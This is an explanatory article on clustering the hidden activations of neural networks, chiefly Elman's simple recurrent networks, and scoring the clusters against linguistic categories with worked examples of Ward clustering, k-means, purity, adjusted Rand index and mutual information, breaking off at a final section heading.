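# Clustering neural activations and comparing the clusters with linguistic categories

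## How activations are clustered and scored against linguistic categories

Clustering neural activations is a method for studying how artificial neural networks process language. A researcher runs words, sentences or recorded speech through a network, saves the activations (the numbers that its internal units produce), and uses a general-purpose algorithm to group similar activations together. The researcher then checks whether the groups match categories that linguists use, such as nouns and verbs, the sounds of a language, or types of sentence. Many of these networks are trained without grammatical labels. If nouns and verbs still fall into separate groups, the network's training doesn't directly explain the distinction, and much of the debate about the method concerns where it comes from.

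Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, clustered the internal states of a small network that he had trained to predict the next word of simple sentences. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) lists then-recent work in the same line that clustered sentence vectors and speech sounds. Researchers have since applied the technique to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and to large language models.

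### From words to vectors

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's output closer to the desired one. An activation vector is the list of activations of all the units in one layer for one input at one moment. A layer of 150 units gives a list of 150 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 150-dimensional space. Inputs with similar activation vectors lie near each other in that space.

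Words come one after another, so a network for language needs some memory of what came before. In Elman's architecture, the simple recurrent network, the hidden layer (the one between input and output) receives the current word together with a copy of its own previous state. A set of extra "context units" holds the copy. In symbols,

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input vector for the word at time $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden layer's activation vector one step earlier, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and $f$ squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state. Since $h_{t-1}$ was itself computed from $h_{t-2}$, traces of words further back survive in it too, though they fade.

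A recurrent network therefore has no single hidden state for a word. The input vector for *dog* is the same in *dog sleeps* and *boy sees dog*, but the hidden state differs because the preceding words differ. Elman warned against calling these hidden states word representations in the conventional sense.

To collect the data, the analyst freezes the weights after training, runs a text through the network and records the hidden state at each word. This gives a table with one row per word of running text and one column per hidden unit. The linguistic labels stay in a separate file. If the network has many layers, the analyst also has to pick a layer. For an input that lasts longer than one step, such as a sentence or a spoken vowel, the analyst has to pick a moment to record or a stretch to average over.

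### One vector per occurrence, or one per word

In linguistics, a type is a word as a dictionary item, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text, so *the dog chased the cat* has five tokens and four types. The table of hidden states has a row for every token. The analyst can cluster those rows as they are, or first average the rows for each type and cluster the mean vectors.

Averaging the vectors for each word is mostly a convenience. It reduces the tree to a few dozen words, which fit on a page, and avoids computing the more than 360 million pairwise distances among 27,000 token vectors. But it hides any differences in how the network represents separate occurrences of the same word. For example, *break* can be a noun or a verb, but its mean vector is a single point somewhere between the two uses.

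Averaging hidden states by word can also make words of the same category cluster together even if the network has learned nothing, a problem that Tony Plate pointed out to Elman and that Elman reported in a footnote. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and in any language the words before nouns differ, on average, from the words before verbs. The mean for *cat* therefore reflects the typical noun context, and the mean for *dog* reflects nearly the same context, so the two means are close together. Elman advised clustering the individual tokens as well and checking that each lies closer to tokens of its own type than to tokens of other types. This check is useful but not sufficient, because tokens of one word also share an input vector, which alone pulls them together with or without training.

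### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the two closest groups of vectors until only one group is left. It needs a measure of distance between vectors, for which the usual choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_m (x_m - y_m)^2}$$

Some analysts prefer cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

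Suppose a network had a single hidden unit whose activations were 0 for *cat*, 1 for *dog*, 5 for *eat* and 7 for *see*. Each word starts as its own cluster. *Cat* and *dog* are closest, so they merge first, followed by *eat* and *see*. The third merge joins the two pairs, and the procedure stops. Clustering $n$ vectors this way always takes $n - 1$ merges.

Once clusters have more than one member, "closest" is ambiguous, so the analyst has to choose a linkage, a rule for measuring the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members of the two clusters, here *dog* and *eat*, which is 4. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, *cat* and *see*, at 7. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each cluster, which is 5.5. The choice affects the shape of the clusters, and single linkage tends to produce long, thin chains whose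 ends may be far apart.

Ward's criterion, which the statistician Joe Ward published in 1963, works with the spread inside clusters. For each cluster, take the squared distance of every member from the cluster's mean, and add these up. Any merge raises the total, and Ward's method always picks the merge that raises it least. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the rise is

$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\,\lVert \bar a - \bar b \rVert^2$$

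where $|A|$ is the number of members of $A$. Merging *cat* and *dog* costs $\frac{1}{2} \times 1^2 = 0.5$, and merging *eat* and *see* costs $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. The two pairs have means of 0.5 and 6, so the last merge costs $\frac{4}{4} \times 5.5^2 = 30.25$. The fraction in front matters: at the same gap between means, joining two clusters of a hundred costs a hundred times as much as joining two single points. So Ward's method is reluctant to fuse large groups and tends to produce compact ones.

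Each merge is final, so an early merge that later looks like a mistake stays in the tree. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, note that finding the best overall grouping is computationally intractable, so this stepwise procedure is a workable approximation that may miss it. They also found that software packages implement "Ward's method" differently. The standard clustering function in the statistics language R, in the version they examined, needed squared distances as input, and a user who supplied ordinary distances could get a very different tree. A paper that reports only "Ward clustering" may not include enough detail for others to reproduce its figure.

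Analysts usually draw the result as a dendrogram, a tree whose leaves are the vectors and whose joints are the merges. Stanford NLP's *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, part of an online textbook, treats it as a history of the merges, read from the leaves upward. The height of each joint shows how far apart the two groups were when they merged. The order of the leaves along the bottom carries almost no information because any joint can rotate, so *dog* might stand beside *eat* in one drawing and *cat* beside *see* in another, and both would show the same tree. The analyst cuts the tree at some height to get separate groups. In the toy example, any cut between 2 and 30.25 yields the same two clusters, and such a long gap suggests that the split is a real feature of the data.

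Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random noise, so a dendrogram is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. Researchers add the branch labels, such as "nouns" or "animals", after seeing what the items on each branch have in common.

The exact method may matter less than this range of options suggests, at least for small recurrent networks. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* tried many ways of clustering hidden units and got similar results with a wide variety of measures.

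### K-means

K-means divides the vectors into $K$ groups so that each vector lies near the mean of its group. It tries to minimize the same quantity as Ward's criterion, the sum of squared distances from the group means, but it moves points between groups instead of building a tree. Stanford NLP's *K-means* describes an algorithm that picks $K$ vectors at random as starting centres and assigns every vector to the nearest centre. The algorithm then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors and reassigns the vectors, repeating these two steps until nothing changes.

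Neither step can raise the sum of squares, so the algorithm eventually stops, but it may stop without reaching the lowest possible sum. For example, with the same four words and $K = 3$, if the starting centres are *cat*, *dog* and *eat*, then *see* joins *eat* and the centre moves to their mean, 6. No word is then nearer to another centre, so the algorithm stops with a sum of squares of 2. If the starting centres are *cat*, *eat* and *see*, then *dog* joins *cat* and the sum is 0.5. The standard remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

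The analyst usually chooses $K$. Minimizing the sum of squares is not a way to choose it, because the best value only shrinks as $K$ grows. For the four words, the best values are 32.75, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 for one, two, three and four clusters. People look for the point where the curve flattens, but it can flatten more than once, and automatic methods for choosing $K$ have failed on real activations. Researchers who set $K$ to the number of categories they hope to find build a linguistic assumption into the result.

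### Scoring the match

Researchers can judge the match by eye for a tree of thirty words, but they need a numerical score for thousands of tokens. The three common scores all compare how the clusters $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$ and the linguistic categories $c_1, \dots, c_J$ divide the same $N$ items.

Purity is the share of items that belong to the commonest category of their cluster:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

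Suppose ten tokens, five nouns and five verbs, are grouped into two clusters. One cluster has 4 nouns and 1 verb, and the other has 1 noun and 4 verbs. The most common category in each cluster accounts for 4 tokens, so purity is $(4 + 4)/10 = 0.80$.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because purity is never lower than the share of the most common category. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the lower bound as 0, but no clustering can reach that. Putting all ten tokens in one cluster already gives a purity of 0.50 here, and it would give 0.60 in a text where 60% of the words were nouns.

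The adjusted Rand index uses pairs of items instead. The ten tokens in the example make 45 pairs. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster, $T$ the number that share a category, and $a$ the number that share both. Each cluster of five contains 10 pairs, so $S = 20$, and likewise $T = 20$. The four nouns in the first cluster make 6 pairs that share both, and so do the four verbs in the second, so $a = 12$.

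The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two divisions agree, whether by keeping the pair together or by keeping it apart. Here that is 29 of 45, or 0.64. But shuffling the labels at random would already give about 0.51 on average. The adjusted version subtracts what chance would produce:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S + T) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{S\,T}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

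$E$ is the number of pairs expected to share both a cluster and a category by chance, here $400/45 \approx 8.9$. The index is $(12 - 8.9)/(20 - 8.9) = 0.28$. A perfect match scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and one worse than chance scores below 0.

Normalised mutual information asks how much a token's cluster tells us about its category. It rests on entropy, the uncertainty about which group an item belongs to, which for the clusters is $H(\Omega) = -\sum_k \frac{|\omega_k|}{N} \log \frac{|\omega_k|}{N}$, with a matching $H(C)$ for the categories. The mutual information is

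$$I(\Omega; C) = \sum_k \sum_j \frac{|\omega_k \cap c_j|}{N} \log \frac{N\,|\omega_k \cap c_j|}{|\omega_k|\,|c_j|}$$

and dividing by the average of the two entropies puts the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(\Omega; C)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(\Omega) + H(C)]}$$

With five nouns and five verbs, a token's category has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the token's cluster changes the odds to 4 to 1, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28 bits. The categories and the clusters each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the normalized score is also 0.28. It matches the adjusted Rand index to two decimals only by coincidence.

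If each of the ten tokens is in its own cluster, purity rises to 1.0 because every cluster is uniform, even though the clustering has not grouped the nouns together or the verbs together. No two tokens share a cluster, so $S$, $a$ and $E$ are all 0 and the adjusted Rand index falls to 0.

| Grouping of the ten tokens | Purity | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
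| All in one cluster | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters, split 4–1 and 1–4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ten clusters of one token | 1.00 | 0 | 0.46 |

In the last column, normalised mutual information rises from 0.28 to 0.46 when each of the ten tokens has its own cluster. Stanford NLP recommends this measure for weighing quality against the number of clusters, because its entropy term is meant to keep the score low in this case. The recommendation holds better for large collections. Ten thousand tokens, half nouns and half verbs, would score 0.14 with one token per cluster. A high score from a small sample split into many clusters is therefore suspect, and purity means very little unless the number of clusters is reported with it.

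The scores also depend on how finely the linguist has drawn the categories, so a clustering can lose points for finding a valid category that is coarser than the labels. Suppose the clusters separate the five nouns from the five verbs perfectly, but the labels divide the nouns into three animate and two inanimate ones. Purity is again 0.80, as in the muddled case above, while the adjusted Rand index is 0.72.

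### Clustering and probing

The more common way to look for linguistic information in a network is a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a linguistic label from activation vectors. As Belinkov and Glass describe the procedure, the researcher freezes the network, runs it on a text with linguistic annotations, records the activations, and trains the classifier to predict, say, each word's part of speech. High accuracy counts as evidence that the activations contain the information. Because a probe is trained on the labels, it can pick out a faint pattern in a few units and ignore everything else. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors by their largest differences, and the researcher compares the groups with the labels only afterward. A good match is therefore stronger evidence than high probe accuracy, although a researcher who tries many layers and many values of $K$ and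 reports the best score is using the labels to select the clusters. A poor match is less informative than a probe's failure, because word class may be in the activations and easy for a probe to find while sentence position or word frequency accounts for more of the distance between vectors and determines the clusters.

### Visible, learned, used

Showing that a network has learned what a noun is and uses that knowledge takes more than finding a cluster of nouns. Each case requires answers to three separate questions: whether the category is visible in the activations, whether training put it there, and whether the network uses it.

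Agreement scores measure only how visible the linguistic categories are in the activations. To find out whether training produced the clusters, a researcher needs to run the same analysis on an untrained network with random weights. Plate warns that some grouping can arise because the hidden state passes along regularities in the text. It also helps to cluster the distributional statistics directly, using counts of which words occur next to which others. If those counts yield the same groups, the groups may reflect the language more than the model.

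Whether a network uses the information in its activations is the hardest thing to establish. Belinkov and Glass point out that a network can contain information without using it, and that most analyses of this kind show only correlation. In one example they cite, a machine translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, a classifier could recover the tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the tense information in the vectors did not reach the translations.

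The direct way to test whether a network uses the information in its activations is to change them and observe the effect on the output. Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a recurrent network's activations whether a singular or a plural verb should follow. They then shifted the hidden activations slightly in the direction that would correct the classifier's errors. The network's predictions of agreement improved, and the effect lasted over the rest of the sentence, which is good evidence that the network used that information. They did not report how the change affected the overall quality of the network's predictions.

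## Nouns and verbs in Elman's word-prediction network

Elman's 1990 network is small enough to describe almost completely. Elman ran several checks on its clusters, and these checks are less famous than the tree of words but in some ways more informative.

### The sentences and the coding

Elman wrote a program that filled short templates with words. The vocabulary of 29 words (18 nouns and 11 verbs) was divided into classes such as humans, food, breakable things and verbs of destruction. The template "human, verb of destruction, breakable thing" gives *woman smash plate*. The sentences had no articles or verb endings. The program produced 10,000 random sentences of two or three words, and Elman joined them into a single stream of about 27,500 words. (The published paper prints the total as 27,534, 27,354 and 27,454 in different places.) Nothing in the stream marked where a sentence ended.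 In the stretch *woman smash plate cat move man break car*, for example, the word after *cat move* could have been either an object or the start of a new sentence.

Elman represented each word as a vector of 31 numbers, with a single 1 in a randomly assigned position and zeros elsewhere. Two positions were unused. Any two different word vectors are orthogonal ($x \cdot y = 0$) and a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so *cat* is as far from *dog* as it is from *smash*. Clustering the input vectors would therefore reveal nothing about word class, and any grouping by word class in the hidden layer must come from the order of the words.

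In the 1998 conference paper *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman says he gave each word its own input unit partly to make learning harder. He also reran the simulation with random codes spread over many units and got similar clusters, so the result doesn't depend on the one-unit-per-word coding.

The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. At each word, it had to predict the vector of the next word. After each prediction, the backpropagation algorithm calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error and adjusted the weights slightly. Training ran through the whole stream six times.

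### How well the network predicted

Scoring the predictions took some care because the word stream isn't fully predictable. After *woman eat*, the templates allow only food, so *sandwich*, *cookie* and *bread* are equally likely, and the best possible output is 1/3 for each. Whichever word comes next, that output is off by 2/3 on the right word and by 1/3 on each of the other two, and the squared errors add up to 0.67. A network with every output at zero would score 1.0. Because perfect knowledge of the grammar doesn't score much better than that, the 0.88 that Elman's network reached against the actual next words is hard to interpret.

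He therefore compared the output with the true odds. For each word in the stream, he gathered all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted what came next, which gave a vector $p$ of probabilities. The network's error against these vectors was 0.053. Since its outputs didn't have to add up to 1, he also computed the cosine similarity between the output $o$ and $p$:

$$\cos(o, p) = \frac{o \cdot p}{\lVert o \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

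A cosine of 1 means that the network had the proportions exactly right. The average was 0.916, with a standard deviation of 0.123.

That is high, but even a network that activated all 29 words equally would score $\sqrt{3/29} \approx 0.32$ after *woman eat*, and more at the start of a sentence, where many nouns are possible. Elman didn't report the score for a simple table of which word follows which. Both of his figures come from the training sentences, but this matters less than usual because, by a rough count, the templates can produce only several hundred different sentences, so 10,000 random draws would include most of them many times.

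### The tree of 29 words

To see how the network did this, Elman averaged the trained network's hidden states for each word and clustered the 29 mean vectors. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995), a later chapter, specifies that he used Euclidean distance.

The last merge in the tree joins all the verbs to all the nouns. The nouns divide into animates and inanimates, and the animates into humans and animals. Lower down, the nouns form six groups that match the six noun classes in Elman's sentence generator one for one, as far as the examples in his paper show.

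| Noun branch | Words | A sentence the templates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | man, woman, boy, girl | *man sleep* |
| Small animals | mouse, cat, dog | *cat chase mouse* |
| Large animals | monster, lion, dragon | *dragon eat man* |
| Food | sandwich, cookie, bread | *girl eat bread* |
| Breakables | plate, glass | *woman smash plate* |
| Other objects | car, book, rock | *rock move* |

Elman chose the names, and some of them describe properties that were not in the data. Nothing in the stream concerned size, and his "large animals" are the nouns that the generator used as aggressors, which smash things and eat people. He described the last group in 1990 as nouns that can be the subject of a verb with no agent, as in *rock move*, and in 1995 as "miscellaneous".

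Elman divided the verbs by whether they take an object. *Think*, *exist* and *sleep*, which never do, are together in the tree, as are *like*, *chase* and *eat*, which always do. The templates give *move* and *break* as examples of his third group, verbs with an optional object, but these two don't form a branch of their own. *Think*, *exist* and *sleep* are between them, so any branch that contains both also contains those three. *Break* is next to *smash*, probably because the generator also used *break* as a verb of destruction. The verbs seem to be grouped by all the contexts they occur in, and whether they take an object is only one part of that.

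Prediction explains many of these groups. The network computes its output from the hidden state, so words that lead to the same prediction can have nearly the same hidden state. *Man* and *woman* come before the same verbs, so training should place them close together. But prediction doesn't explain every branch. In the templates, food and breakables occur only as the last word of a sentence, and the next word is the random start of another sentence. If no word belonged to two noun classes, separating *bread* from *plate* would not have improved the network's predictions. The separation more likely comes from a trace of the preceding verb, *eat* or *smash*, in the copied hidden state. Tony Plate raised a similar concern about averaging.

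### Every occurrence of every word

Elman answered Plate by clustering all of the roughly 27,500 hidden states individually. The resulting tree was too big to print. He reported that its upper part was identical to the tree of 29 words, and that each word's branch then divided into its separate occurrences. No occurrence of any word appeared in another word's branch, and no two occurrences had identical hidden states.

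So averaging didn't create the noun and verb branches. The occurrences of each word also group together in their own branch, but this is less impressive because they share an input vector.

Elman printed the subtrees for some occurrences of *boy* and *girl*. Within each word's branch, occurrences at the beginning of a sentence formed one cluster and those at the end formed another, with some exceptions. The sentence-final occurrences grouped further by the words before them. The sentence-initial occurrences had little to group by, because the previous sentence was unrelated.

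Elman interpreted this geometrically. The step from one use of *boy* to another resembles the corresponding step for *girl*, so a single hidden state can show both which word occurred and what role it played. Traditional symbolic systems need an extra device for this, such as an index that marks *boy* as the first or second boy mentioned. Elman had already warned about calling hidden states word representations, and in 1995 he went further, describing the hidden state as the result of processing the word, which moves the network from one position in the space to another.

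### A word the network had never seen

After training, Elman invented a word, *zog*, and gave it an input vector the network had never received. He generated 10,000 new sentences in which *zog* replaced *man* everywhere, and ran them through the network once with the weights frozen. In the new tree, *zog* appeared among *woman*, *girl* and *boy*, in the place *man* had occupied.

The tree of trained words doesn't rule out that the network stored a separate fact about each one, but it can't have stored anything about *zog*. Backpropagation changes an input weight in proportion to the activity of the input unit, so the weights from a unit that is always off keep their random starting values. If *zog* used one of the two spare positions, as seems likely, its input contributed nothing meaningful, and its place in the tree came from the context. Elman interpreted this as the network expecting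 *man*, or something very much like it, in certain contexts. He suggested that people learning a language may guess at new words in a similar way.

The test is narrow because *zog*'s position reflects only the words that came before it. The verbs that came after couldn't affect it, since a hidden state depends only on the words up to that moment and the network was no longer learning. Elman also didn't report whether the network made sensible predictions after *zog*. The network could hardly have predicted *zog* itself, because the output unit for a spare position has a target of 0 at every step, so training pushed it to stay off. The network could therefore group *zog* with the human nouns without ever predicting it where a human noun belongs.

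In *Extracting higher-level relationships in connectionist models* (1997), the psychologist Gary Marcus made a broader version of this objection to a later network of Elman's. He called the network's success illusory and argued that it couldn't represent abstract relationships that carry over to new instances.

In his 1998 paper, Elman conceded that a network can't handle an input dimension on which it has had no experience, and compared this to a cat that grows up without seeing horizontal stripes. He thought the important question was whether a network can use a familiar word in a position where it has never seen it. He tested this by training a new network on 1,000 sentences in which *boy* occurred as a subject but never as an object. In this language, the verb *talk to* requires a human object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network's predictions following *girl talks to* stayed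 close to the raw counts, and *boy* scored well below the average for the other human nouns. After 10,000 steps, the network predicted *boy* as an acceptable object, and a cluster tree from the same stage showed *boy* among the human nouns. With much more training on the same sentences, the network predicted *boy* less strongly as an object, as if the word's absence from that position had become evidence that it never occurs there.

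This ties a cluster to behaviour more closely than the *zog* test does. Elman's explanation is that *boy* shared enough contexts with *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob* to get a similar hidden state, which led the network to predict it in the same places as those words. But the tree shows the hidden states when the network reads *boy*, whereas its prediction of *boy* after *talk to* depends on the hidden state at *talk to* and on the weights leading to the output unit for *boy*. The cluster and the prediction could easily develop together without one causing the other. Elman didn't test this by changing the hidden states, and he printed no tree from after the prediction faded, which would have shown whether *boy* had also left the human cluster.

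### What Elman thought the trees left out

Elman called the hierarchy in the original tree "soft". Nouns and verbs lie far apart, but the food words are not very far from *car*, *book* and *rock*, and a word can be a marginal member of its category. The tree shows such differences only in the heights at which its branches join.

He also stressed that the network's only information about the categories comes from word order. It can separate words for edible things from words for breakable ones without any other information about eating or breaking. His colleague Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman imagined a fuller model that would learn from the world and from sentences at once, with word meaning arising from the connections between the two.

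His third reservation was that clustering shows which hidden states resemble each other but discards the order in which they occurred, so it can't show how the network gets from one state to the next. This limitation was tolerable for sentences of two or three words.

### Relative clauses and principal components

It became a serious problem a year later in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, when Elman (1991) trained a network on sentences such as *boys who Mary chases feed cats*. Verbs now had to agree with their subjects in number, and some required an object while others allowed or excluded one. Relative clauses could come between a noun and its verb, or contain further relative clauses. The network had 70 hidden units, with smaller layers of 10 units on either side to compress the input and output.

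The network failed to learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman then trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first set had no relative clauses, and the share of complex sentences then rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. On new sentences from the same grammar, the mean cosine between its predictions and the true probabilities was 0.852. After *boys who Mary chases*, it predicted a verb that agreed with *boys*, although *Mary* was closer. It also didn't predict an object after *chases*, whose object, *boys*, had already appeared.

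A tree of words could show little about how the network did this. *Window* is a noun in both *the boy broke the window* and *the window broke*, but it is the object in one and the subject in the other. Averaging its hidden states erases that difference. Clustering the occurrences separately would preserve it, but the tree would still show only how far apart two states are, not in which direction, so it couldn't show whether singular and plural subjects always differ in the same way. Elman had also come to think that much of the network's grammatical knowledge lay in which states could lead to which others, which a tree doesn't show.

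He wanted to watch the hidden state move as a sentence went by, which isn't possible directly in 70 dimensions. Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which the vectors vary most. With $N$ hidden states $h_i$ and their mean $\bar h$, it computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^{\top}$$

and finds directions $v_k$ that satisfy $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$. The number $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variance along $v_k$, and the components are numbered from the largest variance to the smallest. The position of a hidden state $h$ along component $k$ is $v_k \cdot (h - \bar h)$, a single number that can be plotted word by word.

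The second component varied with the number of the main subject. In *boy hears boys* and *boys hear boys*, the two paths differed slightly at the first noun and converged after the verb. In *boy who boys chase chases boy* and its plural counterpart, they stayed apart throughout the relative clause and converged only at the main verb. The difference lasted about as long as the subject's number was needed to predict the verb, which suggests that it was related to agreement. A plot of the first and third components separated subject nouns from object nouns and sorted the verbs by whether they take an object.

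A plot of the first and eleventh principal components showed depth of embedding. A relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it was shifted further. The pattern degraded after about three levels, and the network's predictions worsened most when a clause came between a subject and its verb. The eleventh component can account for at most one eleventh of the total variance, about 9%, because ten others are at least as large. A tree built from distances across all 70 dimensions would mostly reflect the larger differences and could easily miss depth of embedding.

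The method finds only straight directions, as Elman noted, so it may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear network. It also produces 70 components, from which Elman picked the ones that showed a clear pattern for a handful of sentences. He didn't test how often an equally clear pattern would appear by chance. He also didn't shift a hidden state along the second component to see whether the network would then predict a plural verb.

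One of Elman's own plots is a reason for caution. It shows different paths for the two relative clauses in *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, although the network doesn't need to tell them apart to make its predictions. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had likewise trained a network on a finite-state grammar and found traces of the whole path through it in the network's clusters. Elman concluded that context still affects these networks' internal states even where it doesn't affect their behaviour.

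## Whether the clusters are learned or inherited from the text

If context affects a network's hidden states even where the network has no use for it, some of that effect should exist before training. For this reason, Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging hidden states by word can produce word classes even in a network that has learned nothing.

### An untrained network that sorts nouns from verbs

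Take a simple recurrent network with random weights. To keep the arithmetic easy, ignore the function that squeezes its activations, and ignore every word older than the previous one. The hidden state is then a sum of two vectors:

$$h_t = c(w_t) + p(w_{t-1})$$

Here $c(w)$ is the random code the input weights give the current word, and $p(v)$ is the random code the context connections give the previous word. Random vectors in 150 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so we can treat all the codes as exactly orthogonal. We also assume each code has length 1.

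Averaging the hidden states for one word leaves $c(w)$ as it is and replaces $p(v)$ with an average over the words that come before $w$. Suppose *chase* and *like* follow the same words equally often. Their averages over previous words are identical and cancel out, so the squared distance between the two mean vectors is

$$\lVert c(\textit{chase}) - c(\textit{like}) \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 = 2$$

Now compare *chase* with the noun *cat*. Suppose four equally likely words come before *chase*, and four different ones before *cat*. Each average consists of four orthogonal codes with a weight of 1/4, so its squared length is $4 \times \frac{1}{16} = \frac{1}{4}$. Nothing cancels this time, and the squared distance is

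$$2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 2.5$$

If all the verbs share one set of predecessors and all the nouns share the other, any two words of the same category are 2 apart, and any verb and noun are 2.5 apart. Hierarchical clustering will group the verbs together and the nouns together before joining the two groups. Cutting this tree into two clusters gives a purity of 1 and an adjusted Rand index of 1 without any training.

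A real untrained network would be messier. Random codes in 150 dimensions overlap slightly by chance, which typically moves a squared distance of 2 up or down by about 0.16, well below the gap of 0.5. But if the trace of the previous word is half as strong as the code for the current one, the gap shrinks to 0.125, and the chance overlaps could hide it. How clean a tree an untrained network produces therefore depends on its starting weights, so one has to run the network to find out.

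The same arithmetic applies to *zog*, the word that Elman introduced after training. Its code is another random vector, and it appears after the same words as *man*, so even the toy model places it among the human nouns. The *zog* test therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

### What the individual occurrences can settle

When Elman clustered the occurrences of each word individually instead of averaging them, occurrences of the same word still grouped together and the word classes remained, so averaging hadn't created the classes. This doesn't show that training created them, because an untrained network can give the same result.

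If the trace of the previous word in the toy model has length 1/2, two occurrences of *chase* after different words are 0.5 apart in squared distance, while *chase* and *like* after the same word are 2 apart, so each word's occurrences stay together. The branches for whole words still sort into classes, because the average squared distance is 2.375 between occurrences of two different verbs and 2.5 between occurrences of a verb and a noun. This difference of 0.125 is the same as for the mean vectors. Elman didn't report a tree from his network before training, which would have been the direct comparison.

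His tree contains better evidence of learning lower down, among the verbs. An untrained hidden state has information about the current word and earlier ones but none about what usually comes next. Judging by the examples in Elman's templates, *think* and *smell* both follow only human nouns, but *smell* takes an object and *think* doesn't. In the toy model, *think* is no closer to *sleep* than to *smell*. Elman found that the verbs divided roughly by whether they take an object, as one would expect if training had added information about the following word. With only eleven verbs, some of this pattern could be due to chance.

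### Clustering the text instead of the network

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked more directly where the clusters come from. They trained a network with 150 hidden units on Elman's toy grammar and compared its predictions with the true probabilities of the next word. Their network's error was 0.2, compared with 0.05 for Elman's. They suggested that the difference might come from using one input unit per word, but Elman's network did too, so the difference remains unexplained.

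They first averaged the hidden states for each current word, as Elman had. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some of the smaller classes, so averaging doesn't guarantee a clean separation.

They then tried two other ways of assigning vectors to words. In the first, they averaged hidden states by the next word, so the vector for *bread* was the mean of the hidden states just before *bread*. This worked much better. Nouns separated from verbs, the kinds of noun separated very well from each other, and the kinds of verb separated somewhat less precisely. In the second, they averaged the change each word caused in the hidden state, which gave a tree of similar quality.

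The toy model, which has learned nothing, predicts much the same ranking. The table assumes, as before, that the verbs share their four predecessors and the noun has four different ones. It also assumes that the words two steps back are the same on average.

| What is averaged for each word | Squared distance between two verbs, untrained toy model | Squared distance between a verb and a noun, untrained toy model | Tree from Chater and Conkey's trained network |
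|---|---|---|---|
| The state at the word | 2 | 2.5 | Nouns and verbs poorly separated |
| The state just before the word | 0 | 0.5 | Nouns and verbs well separated |
| The change in state at the word | 2 | 3 or more | About as good as for the state just before the word |

The state just before a word doesn't include that word's own code, so only the differences between the preceding words remain. Plate's objection therefore applies most strongly to the two trees that look most like grammar. Chater and Conkey didn't run an untrained network either.

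For each word in the training text, they computed the probabilities of the words that follow it, and clustered those lists of probabilities instead of the network's hidden states. The resulting tree was very similar to the one from the network's states at the current word. They report that the other two trees also have counterparts in the text, one in the probabilities of the preceding words and the other in the change in the expected probabilities when a word arrives.

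The match includes the weak separation of nouns and verbs, which follows from the templates. *Bread* and *sleep* both occur only at the end of a sentence, so counts of the words that follow can't distinguish them, and distinguishing them wouldn't help a network whose only task is to predict the next word.

Elman's tree separates all the nouns from all the verbs, but the gap between *bread* and *sleep* probably comes at least partly from the trace of the preceding word, which is present even without training. The noun-verb division, the most famous in the tree, may therefore depend less on learning than the finer divisions among the verbs do.

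For Chater and Conkey's own network, the match with following words suggests that training shaped the hidden states, since an untrained state contains no information about what comes next. They concluded that the network had successfully sampled the statistics of its text. However, they compared the trees by eye and gave no scores for how well any two agree.

They also argued that no clustering is the "optimal" one that the others approximate, since each way of averaging corresponds to a different statistic. They attributed the limits of the trees to the data, and predicted that a more powerful training method would produce similar clusters. They had such a method, backpropagation through time, which sends the error back through several steps of the sequence instead of stopping at the first copy of the hidden layer. It did far better on two artificial memory tasks, but they didn't repeat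 the cluster analysis with it.

For sentences of two or three words, counts of adjacent words contain most of the information, so a cluster tree can hardly show more. Elman's 1991 network is harder to explain this way, because it kept track of whether the main subject was singular or plural across a relative clause, which counts of adjacent words can't do. But Elman found this using principal components rather than a cluster tree.

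### A comparison by prediction

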